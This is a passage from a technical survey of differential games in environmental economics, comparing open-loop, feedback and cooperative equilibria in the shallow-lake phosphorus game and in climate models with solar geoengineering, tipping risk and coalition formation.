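With so few state variables, a computer can compare every pair of choices at every state. This avoids mistaking a minimum for a maximum, which can happen when solving first-order conditions, and it shows where no Nash equilibrium exists. In DIRESCU, a state without an equilibrium could go unnoticed unless the residuals there were large. The small model can also take any damage function, and Insley and colleagues could solve it for several games and menus, whereas each case of DIRESCU took thousands of machine-hours. Because the small model takes so little computation, a much finer grid and a full deviation check would also be feasible, but they report neither.

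Because the model leaves out capital, regions cannot invest, grow richer or pay for cleaner energy. They can cut emissions only by giving up income, until decarbonisation arrives at no cost in year 150. The regions start at 10 Gt each and together choose 14 Gt at the first date, compared with real-world emissions of roughly 10 Gt of carbon a year from fossil fuels. The model has a single global temperature, so it also leaves out the faster warming of the North and the heat transport that DIRESCU includes, and regions can differ only in their damage and preference parameters. Without consumption or capital, the value of a tonne is measured in units of welfare, so there is no carbon tax in dollars to compare with DIRESCU's \$50 and \$41.

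## The shared lake: how far open-loop and feedback outcomes can differ

The DIRESCU and two-emitter studies report no open-loop equilibrium to compare with their other solutions. Economists have compared cooperation, the open-loop equilibrium and the feedback equilibrium in a smaller commons, a lake shared by several farming communities. Phosphorus from fertiliser enters the lake and feeds algae, and too much phosphorus flips the water from clear to turbid.

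### A lake that can flip

Let $x$ be the phosphorus in the water and $a_i$ the amount that community $i$ discharges. In the standard rescaled form,

$$\dot x=a_1+\dots+a_n-R(x),\qquad R(x)=bx-\frac{x^2}{1+x^2}.$$

The term $bx$ is phosphorus that settles or flows out. The fraction is phosphorus that the sediment releases into the water, slowly at first and then much faster as $x$ rises. $R(x)$ is therefore the lake's net removal, and a total discharge equal to $R(x)$ holds the lake steady at $x$.

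With $b=0.6$, net removal rises to 0.102 at $x=0.41$, falls to 0.090 at $x=0.79$, and then rises again. If the farms slowly raise their total discharge, the lake stays clear until the total passes 0.102. Removal then cannot keep up, and phosphorus climbs to about 1.02, two and a half times its level before the flip. The lake clears again only after the total falls below 0.090. If $b$ is below 0.5, net removal is negative over a range of $x$, and a lake that has crossed that range stays turbid even if all discharge stops.

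Community $i$ maximises

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\big[\ln a_i-c\,x^2\big]\,dt,$$

where $\rho$ is the discount rate and $c$ is the weight it puts on pollution. Like a country's emissions, the discharge benefits one community and the damage falls on all of them. The release from the mud plays the part of thawing permafrost. Unlike the collapse of the Atlantic currents in DIRESCU, the flip involves no chance, since everyone knows where the threshold lies.

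### Fixed plans can leave the lake turbid

*Feedback Nash equilibria for non-linear differential games in pollution control* (Kossioris, Plexousakis and colleagues, 2008) compares the three solutions for two communities, with $b=0.6$, $c=1$ and $\rho=0.03$. A planner brings the lake to $x=0.353$ from any starting level. Because the benefit is logarithmic, this target does not depend on the number of communities.

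In the open-loop equilibrium, each community counts only its own damage, so the outcome matches that of a planner who gives pollution half the weight. The lake then has two stable pollution levels, 0.393 and 1.58, and its starting level determines which one it reaches. If it starts above about 1.24, each community expects the other to keep discharging heavily whatever happens, so cleaning up alone is not worth the cost.

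### One rule for every resting point

In a feedback equilibrium, both communities follow the same rule $h(x)$. A community discharges until the benefit of one more unit, $1/h$, equals the harm to its own future, $-V'(x)$. Putting this into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives

$$\rho V(x)=\ln h(x)-c\,x^2-n+\frac{R(x)}{h(x)}.$$

Differentiating this equation removes $V$ and leaves a differential equation for the rule. As in Dockner and Van Long's pollution game, there is no last date, so no boundary condition selects a single solution. Kossioris and colleagues supply one by choosing a resting level for the lake and requiring each community to discharge $R(x)/n$ there. They then solve the equation numerically outward from that point. Each candidate resting level gives a different rule. They simulate the lake under each rule and keep the one with the highest welfare, assuming the communities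 can coordinate on it.

With two communities, the best resting point for any lake that starts above 0.38 is 0.38. A rule that aimed lower would let the lake drift away again. At that lowest point the rule just touches the curve $R(x)/n$, which gives the condition

$$n\rho+R'(x)=2c\,x\,R(x).$$

The planner's resting point satisfies the same equation with $\rho$ in place of $n\rho$, so $n$ communities that follow the best continuous rule keep the lake where a planner with $n$ times their discount rate would keep it. In the published results, two communities with a discount rate of 1% rest at 0.344, as does a planner with a rate of 2%. The feedback outcome therefore approaches the cooperative one as the discount rate goes to zero, and moves away from it as more communities share the lake. With three communities, the best feedback resting point is 0.417, slightly worse than the clean open-loop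 one at 0.412.

When the lake's initial phosphorus level is between 0.17 and 0.38, the communities do best with a rule under which phosphorus stays at that level. But if phosphorus rises a little, it continues to rise under that rule, and the communities would then prefer to switch to another. Each rule is an equilibrium once chosen, but the choice among rules is unstable because the communities would want to keep choosing again.

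Kossioris and colleagues stress that equilibria with similar resting points can differ in welfare, because welfare also depends on the path to the resting point. In their calculations, the best feedback equilibrium is generally worse than the open-loop one, and so also worse than cooperation. The differences are small for lakes that start between 0.19 and 0.46.

### Strategy function–value function iteration

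The method of Kossioris and colleagues requires a continuous rule and a smooth value function, and it can leave the rule undefined at some states. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2026) drops both requirements. Its method, strategy function–value function iteration, works as follows for a lake with phosphorus as its only state variable.

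1. Choose closely spaced levels of phosphorus and guess a value function $V$ and a rule $h$. The guess for $V$ assumes that the lake rests at each level, and adjusts the result so that value always falls as pollution rises.
2. At every level $x$, insert the current $V(x)$ into the equation for $\rho V$ above and solve it for $h(x)$. If the equation has several solutions, take the one closest to the previous rule. Once the iteration has nearly settled, take the one for which $-1/h$ is closest to the slope of $V$.
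3. Simulate the lake from every level with all communities following the new rule, and add up the discounted payoffs. Replace $V$ with the average of its old value and this total.
4. Repeat from step 2 until neither the rule nor the value function changes.

The choice in step 2 matters because the equation usually has two solutions. At $x=1$ in the two-community game, $V$ is about $-120$, and discharges of 0.037 and 0.44 per community both satisfy the equation. The smaller discharge lets the lake slowly clear, and the larger one fills it with phosphorus. The smaller discharge is the correct solution because the slope of $V$ near $x=1$ is about $-27$, which matches $-1/0.037$ and not $-1/0.44 \approx -2.3$.

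DIRESCU's algorithm also relies on first-order conditions, but it solves both regions' conditions together and takes the slopes from next year's fitted value functions. The lake method has no final date, and it needs only one rule because the communities are identical. It finds the discharge from the level of $V$ and uses the slope only to choose between solutions. A kink in $V$ makes the slopes near it inaccurate but hardly affects the levels, so the method can handle rules that jump. Step 3 values a rule by following it into the distant future instead of one year ahead.

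The false solutions of the earlier tipping example, where a region's payoff is at a local minimum, cannot arise here because, for a given slope of $V$, a community's payoff in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation has a single peak. The method may still fail to converge from a poor initial guess, and Cai and colleagues add a constant to their starting value function to make the result more accurate near the resting points. It finds one equilibrium, which may not be the best.

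### Why the two studies reach opposite verdicts

Cai and colleagues conclude that the feedback outcome is remarkably close to cooperation and that the open-loop outcome is generally much worse. This appears to contradict the 2008 result, but different parameters do not explain the disagreement. Cai and colleagues measure phosphorus in units 2.4 times smaller, and after conversion their case with little mud has $b=0.6$, $c=1$ and a discount rate of about 3%, the same values that Kossioris and colleagues used. The table gives the stable resting points in the 2008 units.

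| | Cooperation | Open-loop | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two communities, Kossioris and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.393 or 1.58 | 0.38 |
| Two communities, Cai and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.40 or 1.59 | 0.37 |
| Three communities, Kossioris and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.412 (the clean one) | 0.417 |
| Three communities, Cai and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.41 or 1.90 | 0.38 |

The cooperative and open-loop columns agree. The feedback levels in the newer study are slightly lower, which with three communities puts them below the open-loop level instead of above it. The difference between the studies is probably numerical error. At a level of 0.38, the equilibrium conditions for three communities imply a total discharge that exceeds what the lake removes by well under 1%, so an exact path would rise slowly, but a computed one can appear to have settled.

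The conclusions differ because of the starting state. We can solve the 2008 equations from several starting levels and compare one community's welfare under each solution. A welfare difference of 10 units is equivalent to the community permanently losing 26% of its discharge.

| Starting level of phosphorus | Cooperation | Open-loop | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | −104 | −104 | −104 |
| 1.0 | −116 | −117 | −120 |
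| 1.58 | −126 | −155 | −131 |
| 2.5 | −136 | −163 | −141 |

The figures in the last row match those of Cai and colleagues for the dirtiest lake they consider, once converted to the same units. Which equilibrium is better depends on the lake's starting state. The 2008 ranking is right for a moderately polluted lake, where the open-loop equilibrium is almost as good as cooperation and the feedback equilibrium is worse. For a very polluted lake, the feedback equilibrium is much better, because communities with feedback rules clean up the lake and communities with fixed plans leave it turbid.

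The shape of the rule explains the reversal. Each community discharges about 0.051 when $x$ is 0.38, only 0.034 when $x$ is 0.85, and 0.10 when $x$ is 2.5. When $x$ is between roughly 0.4 and 0.85, a community that adds phosphorus can expect the others to cut back, the same incentive that raised emissions in the two-period carbon game. At higher levels the rule slopes upward, so a community that cuts its own discharge can expect the others to cut theirs as the water improves, which gives it a reason to discharge less.

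Even where the feedback equilibrium comes close to cooperation, the remaining welfare gap is easier to judge as an equivalent loss of discharge. From the dirtiest start, Cai and colleagues report welfare for two communities of $-67$ under cooperation and $-71$ in the feedback equilibrium. At their discount rate, this gap is equivalent to permanently losing about a sixth of one's discharge. With three communities, the figures are $-77$ and $-86$, and the loss is about a third. Long-run discharge with two communities is 0.34 in their units under both solutions, but this is weak evidence that the two solutions are close. Net removal hardly changes with phosphorus near its first peak, so almost any policy that keeps the lake clear ends up at about the same discharge.

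Cai and colleagues also solve a case with more mud, which lowers $b$ to about 0.45. Removal is then negative between phosphorus levels of 1.48 and 3.88 in their units, so a lake above 1.48 cannot clear even with no discharge. All three solutions now have a clear and a turbid steady state, with the threshold between 1.4 and 1.5. Feedback rules can clear a lake that fixed plans would leave turbid, but only if its phosphorus level is still low enough for it to recover.

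### Letting the mud change

Mud builds up as phosphorus settles, and it releases phosphorus for decades. Cai and colleagues therefore add the mud, $M$, as a second state variable, with $P$ for phosphorus in their own units:

$$\dot M=sP-\eta M-rM\,\frac{P^2}{P^2+q^2}.$$

Here $s=0.7$ is the rate at which phosphorus settles, $\eta=0.001$ the rate of permanent burial, $r=0.019$ the maximum rate of release and $q=2.4$ the level at which release reaches half its maximum. The estimates come from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Solving the game now requires a grid of 201 by 201 nodes instead of 601 points on a line. Cai and colleagues describe the result as the first feedback solution of the two-variable lake game.

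| | Cooperation | Open-loop | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting points ($P$, $M$), two communities | (0.78, 194) | (0.87, 190), (2.34, 160), (3.37, 173) | (0.81, 193) |
| Welfare from the worst start, two communities | −130 | −137 | −132 |
| Resting points ($P$, $M$), three communities | (0.78, 194) | a single turbid one | (0.87, 190) |

Under the feedback rules the lake ends up clear from every state on the grid, whereas with three communities and fixed plans it always ends up turbid. The grid covers only mud levels from 150 to 200. If mud stayed constant, a lake would become impossible to clear only above about 215, so the grid leaves out the range where a flip to turbid water is hardest to reverse.

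The calculation is also less accurate than with one variable, because step 2 now needs the slope of $V$ in the direction of $M$. The computer estimates this slope from neighbouring nodes, and the estimate is unreliable near a jump. Accuracy often drops to two digits on the polluted side of the grid. Errors are also large in a strip around the line that separates lakes the communities clear at once from lakes they leave turbid for a while. These errors do not affect the solution outside the strip, because no path enters it from outside. A grid this dense would be infeasible for a model with ten variables, such as DIRESCU.

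### Which equilibrium the players choose

Both lake studies compute one feedback equilibrium out of many. *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2026) derives all the symmetric equilibria of a game with one state variable and applies the result to van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's climate game, which is related to the two-period carbon game but richer. Earlier authors had either excluded rules that jump or allowed them only in combinations that avoided technical problems. Under either restriction, some players have no best reply, or one player's permitted rules depend on what the others choose. Jaakkola and Wagener define the path of the stock for any combination of rules, including those that jump, so every player's payoff is always well defined.

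Most of the literature relies on the straight-line equilibrium, which is nearly the worst. Any equilibrium whose value function has no jumps is at least as good for every starting stock. In a calibrated example, the best equilibrium closes between 50% and 100% of the welfare gap between the straight-line equilibrium and cooperation.

The good equilibria rely on a threat built into the countries' emission rules. When the carbon stock reaches a low target level, countries cut their total emissions to what nature removes. If any country then emits more and pushes the stock above the target, all countries emit a little more, and the stock drifts to a much higher long-run level. Countries keep to the target because they prefer it to this drift. Nobody needs to remember who broke the agreement, because the rules depend only on the stock.

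An accidental rise in the stock would also set off the threatened drift, and the countries would then all be better off if they could agree to start again. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge that from some states none of their equilibria would survive such renegotiation. They also find equilibria worse than the straight-line one. At high carbon levels, every country may emit heavily because no single country could stop the rise alone.

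The lake game has the same feature. Engelbert Dockner and Florian Wagener, whose *Markov-perfect Nash equilibria in models with a single capital stock* (2013) develops conditions for such games, had already found a lake rule that covers every state and has a jump. Cai and colleagues reproduce this jump numerically. Their algorithm also settled on a rule with a jump in a pollution game for which Franz Wirl proved in 2007 that only one continuous equilibrium exists. A modeller who uses only smooth functions, such as the Chebyshev polynomials in DIRESCU, may therefore be selecting an equilibrium without meaning to.

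### A regional climate model with the opposite ranking

*Regional Climate Change Policy under Positive Feedbacks and Strategic Interactions* (Brock and Xepapadeas, 2018) compares open-loop, feedback and cooperative policy in a climate model with polar amplification. The model includes heat transport like DIRESCU's, as well as melting ice, which exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Warming is proportional to cumulative emissions. The model extends a planner's version, and the 2017 article on that version estimates that ignoring polar amplification could bias the carbon tax by up to 20% and cost up to 2% of consumption.

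To obtain feedback rules, Brock and Xepapadeas replace their model with a linear-quadratic approximation. They tested it by solving the open-loop game with both the original model and the approximation, and the steady states were very close. In the version published in 2019, they note that the feedback steady states are higher than the open-loop ones, which they regard as expected. The two-period carbon game has the same ordering. This test of the open-loop solution does not rule out better feedback equilibria with curved or jumping rules in the original model.

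Feedback moves the clean steady state toward cooperation in the lake game with two communities, but moves the steady state away from cooperation in this climate model. The two models differ in both the physical system and the kind of rule. Jaakkola and Wagener improve on the outcome under straight-line rules without changing the climate equations, which shows that the kind of rule alone can account for much of such a gap.

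### How far the optimistic reading holds

Ohio State University, where Cai works, presented the lake results as encouraging for fisheries, groundwater and the climate. In its announcement, *New Research Offers Better Tools to Manage Shared Natural Resources* (2026), Cai suggests that users who follow responsive strategies can protect the environment and maximise welfare "without needing heavy-handed regulations". The paper adds the condition that agents be "incentivized or compelled" to follow the feedback strategy, and compelling them would be a form of regulation.

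An equilibrium is self-enforcing once everyone expects it, but the lake game has many equilibrium rules, and the communities still have to arrive at the same one. Each community must also take its own damage fully into account, observe the phosphorus in the water and trust the others to react as the rule prescribes. The communities are identical in both lake studies. In DIRESCU, the regions are unequal and the feedback taxes are less than half the planner's.

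The number of players matters most. Both studies' published results cover at most three communities, but the condition $n\rho+R'(x)=2c\,x\,R(x)$ extends the analysis to more. For the low-mud lake with a discount rate of 3%, five communities could still keep it at about 0.53. With six, the lowest resting point to which the lake would return after a small accidental rise is about 1.35, where it is turbid. A planner for the same six communities would still choose 0.353. Because the condition depends on the number of communities multiplied by the discount rate, lowering the rate to 1% raises the limit from five communities to sixteen, still far fewer than the number of governments that set climate policy.

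## Climate games solved by formula: solar geoengineering and coalitions under tipping

Some climate games, unlike the lake game and DIRESCU, can be solved without a grid of states. If the payoffs and climate equations have the right form, each region's value function is linear or quadratic, and the modeller only has to solve for a few coefficients.

### Matching coefficients

Suppose region $i$ gains $B_i(e_i)$ from its emissions and loses $c_iS$ to a carbon stock $S$, a fraction $\delta$ of which survives each period. Guess that its value function is a straight line, $V_i(S)=A_i-\varphi_iS$, and put the guess into the Bellman equation:

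$$A_i-\varphi_iS=\max_{e_i}\Big\{B_i(e_i)-c_iS+\beta\Big[A_i-\varphi_i\Big(\delta S+\sum_j e_j\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Both sides are linear in $S$, so they agree at every stock only if their slopes match, which requires $\varphi_i=c_i+\beta\delta\varphi_i$, or $\varphi_i=c_i/(1-\beta\delta)$. The first-order condition, $B_i'(e_i)=\beta\varphi_i$, doesn't contain the stock. Each region's emissions therefore don't depend on what the others have done, and no region can influence the others' later emissions by changing its own. With several carbon and temperature variables, $\varphi_i$ becomes a vector that solves a small linear system.

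A quadratic guess works similarly, as it did at each date of the two-period carbon game. The emission rules are then linear in the state, and each region's coefficients appear in the other regions' equations. Either guess works only if the right side of the Bellman equation has the same powers of the state as the left. A lower limit on emissions or a tipping probability that rises with temperature usually breaks this match.

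### How much sulfur to inject

Solar geoengineering cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, most plausibly with sulfur particles released in the stratosphere. Meier and Traeger (2022), in *SolACE*, solve a game in which regions choose both their carbon emissions and their sulfur injections. They build on Traeger's Analytic Climate Economy, in which welfare is the logarithm of consumption and damage depends on an exponential of temperature. Its value functions are linear in the state variables when these include that exponential and the logarithm of capital.

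Sulfur threatens that linearity because its effect has diminishing returns. Particles clump together at high doses. In the climate simulations that Meier and Traeger use, 2 million tonnes of sulfur a year offset 1.11 watts of heating per square metre, and 50 million tonnes offset only 5.63. They capture this with a formula for total heating, measured in units of carbon dioxide:

$$f_0+f_1m+\Big(f_2-f_3\Big(\frac mS\Big)^n\Big)S,\qquad n=0.69,$$

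where $m$ is atmospheric carbon relative to its pre-industrial level, $S$ is sulfur in millions of tonnes a year, and the $f$'s are fitted constants. Let $\gamma$ be the discounted damage from one more unit of heating and $d$ the damage and cost of one more million tonnes of sulfur, both as shares of output. A planner injects sulfur until the last tonne does as much good as harm:

$$(1-n)\,\gamma f_3\Big(\frac mS\Big)^n=d+\gamma f_2.$$

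Only the ratio of carbon to sulfur appears here, so the best injection is proportional to carbon:

$$S=z\,m,\qquad z=\Big(\frac{(1-n)\,\gamma f_3}{d+\gamma f_2}\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Substituting this rule into the heating formula makes every term except $f_0$ a constant times $m$. Heating is therefore again linear in carbon, and the linear value function still works.

The number $d$ matters most and is the least well known. Operating costs are about \$2.3 billion per million tonnes of sulfur. Meier and Traeger put the damage from side effects such as altered rainfall, ozone loss and acid rain at 0.1% of output, a rough figure from earlier studies. That is about \$135 billion, nearly sixty times the operating cost. In their global calibration this gives $z\approx1.7$. Halving $d$ raises $z$ to about 3.8, so the planner would inject more than twice as much.

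### Free riders and free drivers

Winds spread sulfur across borders. Suppose that regions A and B can both inject, and that a share $\alpha_A$ of the effect of A's sulfur reaches B and a share $\alpha_B$ of B's reaches A. Each region wants the total overhead to be its own $z$ times the carbon level, where $z$ now counts only its own damage. If both inject, then

$$S_A+\alpha_BS_B=z_Am,\qquad S_B+\alpha_AS_A=z_Bm,$$

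and solving the pair gives region A's rule:

$$S_A=\frac{z_A-\alpha_Bz_B}{1-\alpha_A\alpha_B}\,m.$$

With the spillovers of 0.9 that Meier and Traeger use, small differences in how much sulfur the regions want lead to large differences in how much they inject. If $z_B=4$ and $z_A=3.8$, A wants only 5% less sulfur than B but injects about a third as much. If $z_A$ falls below 3.6, only B injects.

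A region that gets much more cooling than it wants may take countermeasures, which Meier and Traeger represent as negative sulfur. These could be a chemical that offsets the cooling or, in the interpretation they prefer, political pressure that forces the other region into a less effective programme. Countermeasures cost money and undo only part of the harm, so within some range the region dislikes the extra sulfur but does nothing.

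The economist Martin Weitzman called this problem free-driving. Countries free-ride on each other's emission cuts, so the world gets too few. But cooling with sulfur can be so cheap that the region wanting the most supplies it alone, and everyone else gets more than they want. Meier and Traeger distinguish two degrees of free-driving. In the milder one, another region may object to the last tonne of sulfur but still be better off than with none. If the programme leaves that region worse off overall, the injecting region is a free driver in the full sense.

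Together, these rules form a feedback Nash equilibrium. Meier and Traeger looked only for rules proportional to carbon, so other equilibria may exist.

### Carbon taxes under someone else's sunshade

For a region that injects alone, the social cost of carbon is

$$\mathrm{SCC}_A=\frac{Y_A}{M_{\text{pre}}}\Big[a_A+f_1\gamma_A-\Big(\Big(\frac{f_3}{z_A^{\,n}}-f_2\Big)\gamma_A-d_A\Big)z_A\Big]\tilde\phi_A.$$

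- $Y_A$ is the region's output and $M_{\text{pre}}$ the pre-industrial carbon stock.
- $a_A$ is the net harm that carbon dioxide does directly, mainly by acidifying the ocean. Sulfur does nothing about it.
- $f_1\gamma_A$ is the harm from warming without geoengineering.
- The last term in the square brackets is the relief from the extra sulfur that each extra tonne of carbon brings, after subtracting the sulfur's own damage.
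- $\tilde\phi_A$ accounts for how long carbon stays in the air.

The relief is always positive for a region that chooses its own sulfur, so geoengineering lowers its carbon tax. For a region that injects nothing, $\alpha_Bz_B$ replaces $z_A$ and the damage from B's sulfur replaces $d_A$, so the relief can be negative. Each tonne this region emits leads B to inject more sulfur, which the region doesn't want. It may then tax carbon more heavily than it would without geoengineering. When one region injects and the other takes countermeasures, a further term raises the tax in both. Emissions don't respond to the carbon stock in this game, so regions react to each other's carbon only through sulfur.

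### China alone

Meier and Traeger simulate the game with the twelve RICE regions, after raising RICE's damages by 50%. Only the United States and China can inject sulfur. The other regions can respond only by changing their emissions. The European Union, Japan and the group of other high-income countries already price carbon above what the game predicts, so Meier and Traeger scale up these regions' damages to match those prices. All regions lose 0.1% of output per million tonnes of sulfur, but Meier and Traeger assume that China perceives a loss of only 0.05%.

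China then injects $3.77\,m$ million tonnes a year, about 6 million at the start and 10 million by 2100, and the United States injects none. Warming in 2100 is 1.5 °C instead of 3 °C, but it keeps rising as carbon accumulates and peaks at 2.2 °C around 2165. Every region lowers its carbon tax, by 31% in India, 27% in China, 19% in the United States and 12% in Russia, and emissions rise.

Most regions gain. By 2100 consumption per person is 2.8% higher in India and 2.2% higher in Africa. Russia, which suffers least from warming, loses in present value over the whole period. In 2025 every region except Africa and India would prefer slightly less sulfur, so China is a free driver at the margin, but it also provides a public good for most of the world.

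China's role follows from the assumption that it worries half as much about side effects, which Meier and Traeger chose as an illustration, not an estimate of any government's attitude. Since the rule is so sensitive to $d$, the 1.5 °C is best read as an example of what one determined region could do. The simulation also has no uncertainty, and the injections never stop. In reality, a stoppage would expose the world to the warming that the sulfur had masked, and the model's lower carbon taxes would already have let more carbon build up.

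### A separate optimisation at each date

Linear games can also be solved without value functions. The method of Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues (2025), in *An Integral Transformation Approach to Differential Games*, requires the state to enter its law of motion and the payoffs linearly and never to multiply an action. The actions may enter in any nonlinear way.

Take two countries that emit $E_1$ and $E_2$ into a stock with $\dot S=E_1+E_2-kS$. Country $i$ loses $c_iS$ per unit of time and discounts at the rate $r$. A tonne emitted today has shrunk to $e^{-k\tau}$ after $\tau$ years, so the present value of all the damage it will ever do to country $i$ is $c_i/(r+k)$. We can charge the country this amount on the day of the emission instead of tracking the stock:

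$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\big[B_i(E_i)-c_iS\big]dt=-\frac{c_iS_0}{r+k}+\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\Big[B_i(E_i)-\frac{c_i}{r+k}\,(E_1+E_2)\Big]dt.$$

The right side no longer depends on the stock, except through its fixed starting value $S_0$. Each date is now a separate game, and with these payoffs it is Kotchen's static game with $a_i=c_i/(r+k)$. Solving it date by date gives an open-loop equilibrium, which is also a feedback equilibrium because the best emissions don't depend on the stock.

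If damages or technologies change over time, the charge per tonne changes too, but each date can still be treated separately. The method also works when the data jump suddenly. Boucekkine and colleagues note that their method doesn't determine whether other equilibria exist, and they discuss uniqueness only among linear rules.

They apply it to a rich North and a poorer South that can pay to remove greenhouse gases from the air, for instance by planting forests. The North can also help to improve the South's removal technology. In DIRESCU no region sends money abroad, because the giver gets nothing back, but here better removal in the South lowers the stock of greenhouse gases, which harms both countries. With logarithmic welfare, the South still receives less help than a planner would give it, and it invests too little in removal. If the help improves removal only slightly compared with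 the emissions that production creates, the planner doesn't subsidise the South's efforts either.

Boucekkine and colleagues also let countries guard against the possibility that their model is too optimistic. This caution brings the equilibrium closer to the planner's solution. Insley and colleagues found the opposite when temperature became more volatile, so uncertainty can raise or lower the gains from cooperation, depending on its kind.

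### Coalitions before and after tipping

With quadratic damage, regions again react to one another, but a game with twelve unequal regions can still have an exact solution. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* uses such a game to study which regions would form a climate coalition and how membership changes as the world warms. The only state is global temperature $T$, which rises by 0.0021 °C for every billion tonnes of carbon emitted. Region $i$ gains $\alpha_iq_i-\tfrac12\beta_iq_i^2$ from its emissions $q_i$ and loses $\tfrac12\rho_iT^2+\eta_iT$ to warming. Coalition members get a bonus from shared technology and easier trade, worth 0.6% of their gains if every region joins and proportionally less in a smaller coalition. A tipping event permanently doubles all damages. Its chance per year is $0.007\,(T-2)$ above 2 °C and zero below, so at 3 °C it is 0.7%.

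The solution starts with the world after tipping, which is deterministic. The value functions are quadratic in temperature, and emissions fall linearly as temperature rises. Each player's $T^2$ coefficient depends on the other players' coefficients only through the response of total world emissions to temperature, so the problem for any coalition reduces to one equation in one unknown. This equation has exactly one solution with sensible properties, provided that the value functions are smooth, which excludes discontinuous emission rules of the kind Jaakkola and Wagener studied.

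Before tipping, with $H(T)$ for the chance of the event per year, each player's equation has an extra term:

$$H(T)\,\big[V^{\text{after}}(T)-V^{\text{before}}(T)\big].$$

This is why the world after tipping has to be solved first. Above 2 °C, $H(T)$ is linear, so its product with a quadratic contains $T^3$. A quadratic guess then has three coefficients to satisfy four conditions. A cubic guess has four coefficients for five conditions, and for higher powers the squared slope of the value function grows faster than any term that could balance it. The value functions before tipping therefore need a numerical solution, which uses degree-six Chebyshev polynomials and seven nodes between 2 °C and 4 °C. For a coalition of four, this gives 63 equations in 63 unknowns.

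The treatment of temperatures below 2 °C is less convincing. The risk of tipping there is zero, and the paper uses the parabola that would apply if tipping could never happen. But regions at 1.9 °C in a warming world know they will soon face the risk, and their value functions should reflect it. The parabola is only one of many solutions of the equation below 2 °C, and the right one must join the numerical solution above. In the published results, emissions drop suddenly when the world reaches 2 °C. If the value functions joined, the drop should mostly disappear, because the risk starts from zero and regions would have begun cutting emissions earlier.

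### Which coalitions form

Twelve regions can form 4,083 coalitions. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The calculation solves the game for every coalition at each temperature and, if several are stable, selects the one with the highest total payoff. Members split the joint payoff according to the Shapley value, which gives each member the amount it adds to the payoff, averaged over all the orders in which the coalition could have assembled.

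The simulation starts in 2025 at 1.48 °C of warming with all twelve regions in the coalition, and members drop out as the world warms. India leaves around 2046, when warming reaches 2 °C. The group of other Asian countries leaves after the tipping event, which occurs in 2060 in the simulation. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the other high-income countries stay throughout.

Warming drives members out because they account for the whole coalition's damage. As that damage mounts, they have to cut emissions faster than outsiders do, so leaving saves them more. The paper proves this widening gap for identical regions without the membership bonus. The threat of tipping makes every region more cautious, but it also makes leaving more attractive. In the simulation the second effect is stronger, so the threat raises total emissions.

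Under full cooperation, tipping can raise or lower emissions. In DIRESCU, carbon taxes fall after tipping because regions can no longer prevent it. That motive for cutting emissions disappears here too, but each further degree of warming does twice as much damage after tipping, which is a reason to emit less.

Payments between members help to hold the coalition together. Without them, the coalition shrinks as the world approaches 2 °C. The paper also replaces the bonus with a penalty on outsiders at the same rate, which produces coalitions of about the same size. The penalty leads to deeper emission cuts around the tipping event, while the bonus leads to a higher total payoff. If members bear half the cost of the penalties they impose, the penalty loses much of its advantage.

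A coalition of only the four high-income regions achieves hardly more than no coalition, while a coalition of the eight emerging and developing regions comes close to full cooperation. At a common carbon price, a region's emissions cut is proportional to $1/\beta_i$, so China would make about 36% of the world's cuts and the four high-income regions together about 18%. The regions whose membership matters least for the climate are the most likely to stay in a coalition.

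The regions' strategic choices have very little effect on temperature in this calibration. If no region counted any damage, the estimated parameters would put world emissions at about 12.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with the roughly 11.8 billion implied by the simulated warming between 2025 and 2046. Full cooperation delays 2 °C of warming by only one year. The benefit function treats all of a region's output as coming from its emissions and leaves out clean energy, so cutting emissions is extremely expensive. The pattern of joining and leaving may carry over to a model with cheaper abatement, but the paper doesn't test that.

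The lasting core of rich regions isn't fully robust either. When damage rises with the fourth power of temperature, the European Union and the other high-income countries leave and later rejoin. The value functions also assume that each coalition lasts forever, although the coalition keeps changing in the simulation, so regions don't anticipate the departures.

### One country at a time

When several coalitions are stable, choosing the one with the highest total payoff is convenient, but it doesn't predict which one will form. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) instead models how a coalition forms. Countries join or leave one at a time, each with a probability proportional to what it would gain from the move. This is a Markov process, a random sequence in which the next step depends only on the current coalition.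 It ends when no country wants to join or leave, but it can also cycle forever. The underlying emissions game is static and has an exact solution for every coalition.

A country that leaves a coalition may lose money or reputation. Grabisch and colleagues find that the prospect of such a loss can enlarge the final coalition. Their formulas show how in an example with three countries that each gain $e-\tfrac12e^2$ from emitting $e$. Pollution does $0.05E^2$ of damage to each of countries 1 and 2, where $E$ is total emissions, and none to country 3.

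| Coalition | Total emissions | Payoffs of 1 and 2 | Payoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 0.156 each | 0.500 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.14 | 0.179 each | 0.500 |
| All three | 1.88 | 0.254 each | 0.430 |

If leaving is free, the process always ends with a coalition of countries 1 and 2. Country 3 may start the agreement, but it leaves once the others join and it has to cut emissions for their sake. If leaving costs 0.08, a country 3 that starts the agreement stays, and all three end up in it. Country 3 starts the agreement with a probability of 62%, because countries get a payoff of zero until somebody forms a coalition, and country 3 has the most to gain from ending that. This convention has no obvious counterpart in real negotiations. If country 1 or 2 starts the agreement, country 3 never joins, whatever the cost of leaving.

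Payments are a gentler way to get the same result. Grabisch and colleagues share the joint payoff according to what each country adds when it joins, minus what is lost when it leaves, averaged over the possible sequences. In the sequences where country 3 starts and the others follow, it receives 0.5, as much as it would get outside, and the other two receive 0.219 each on average, more than the 0.179 they would get without it. But countries ignore these payments when they decide whether to join or leave. If they took them into account, the agreement would need little or no penalty to hold.

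### Exact answers for numerical solvers

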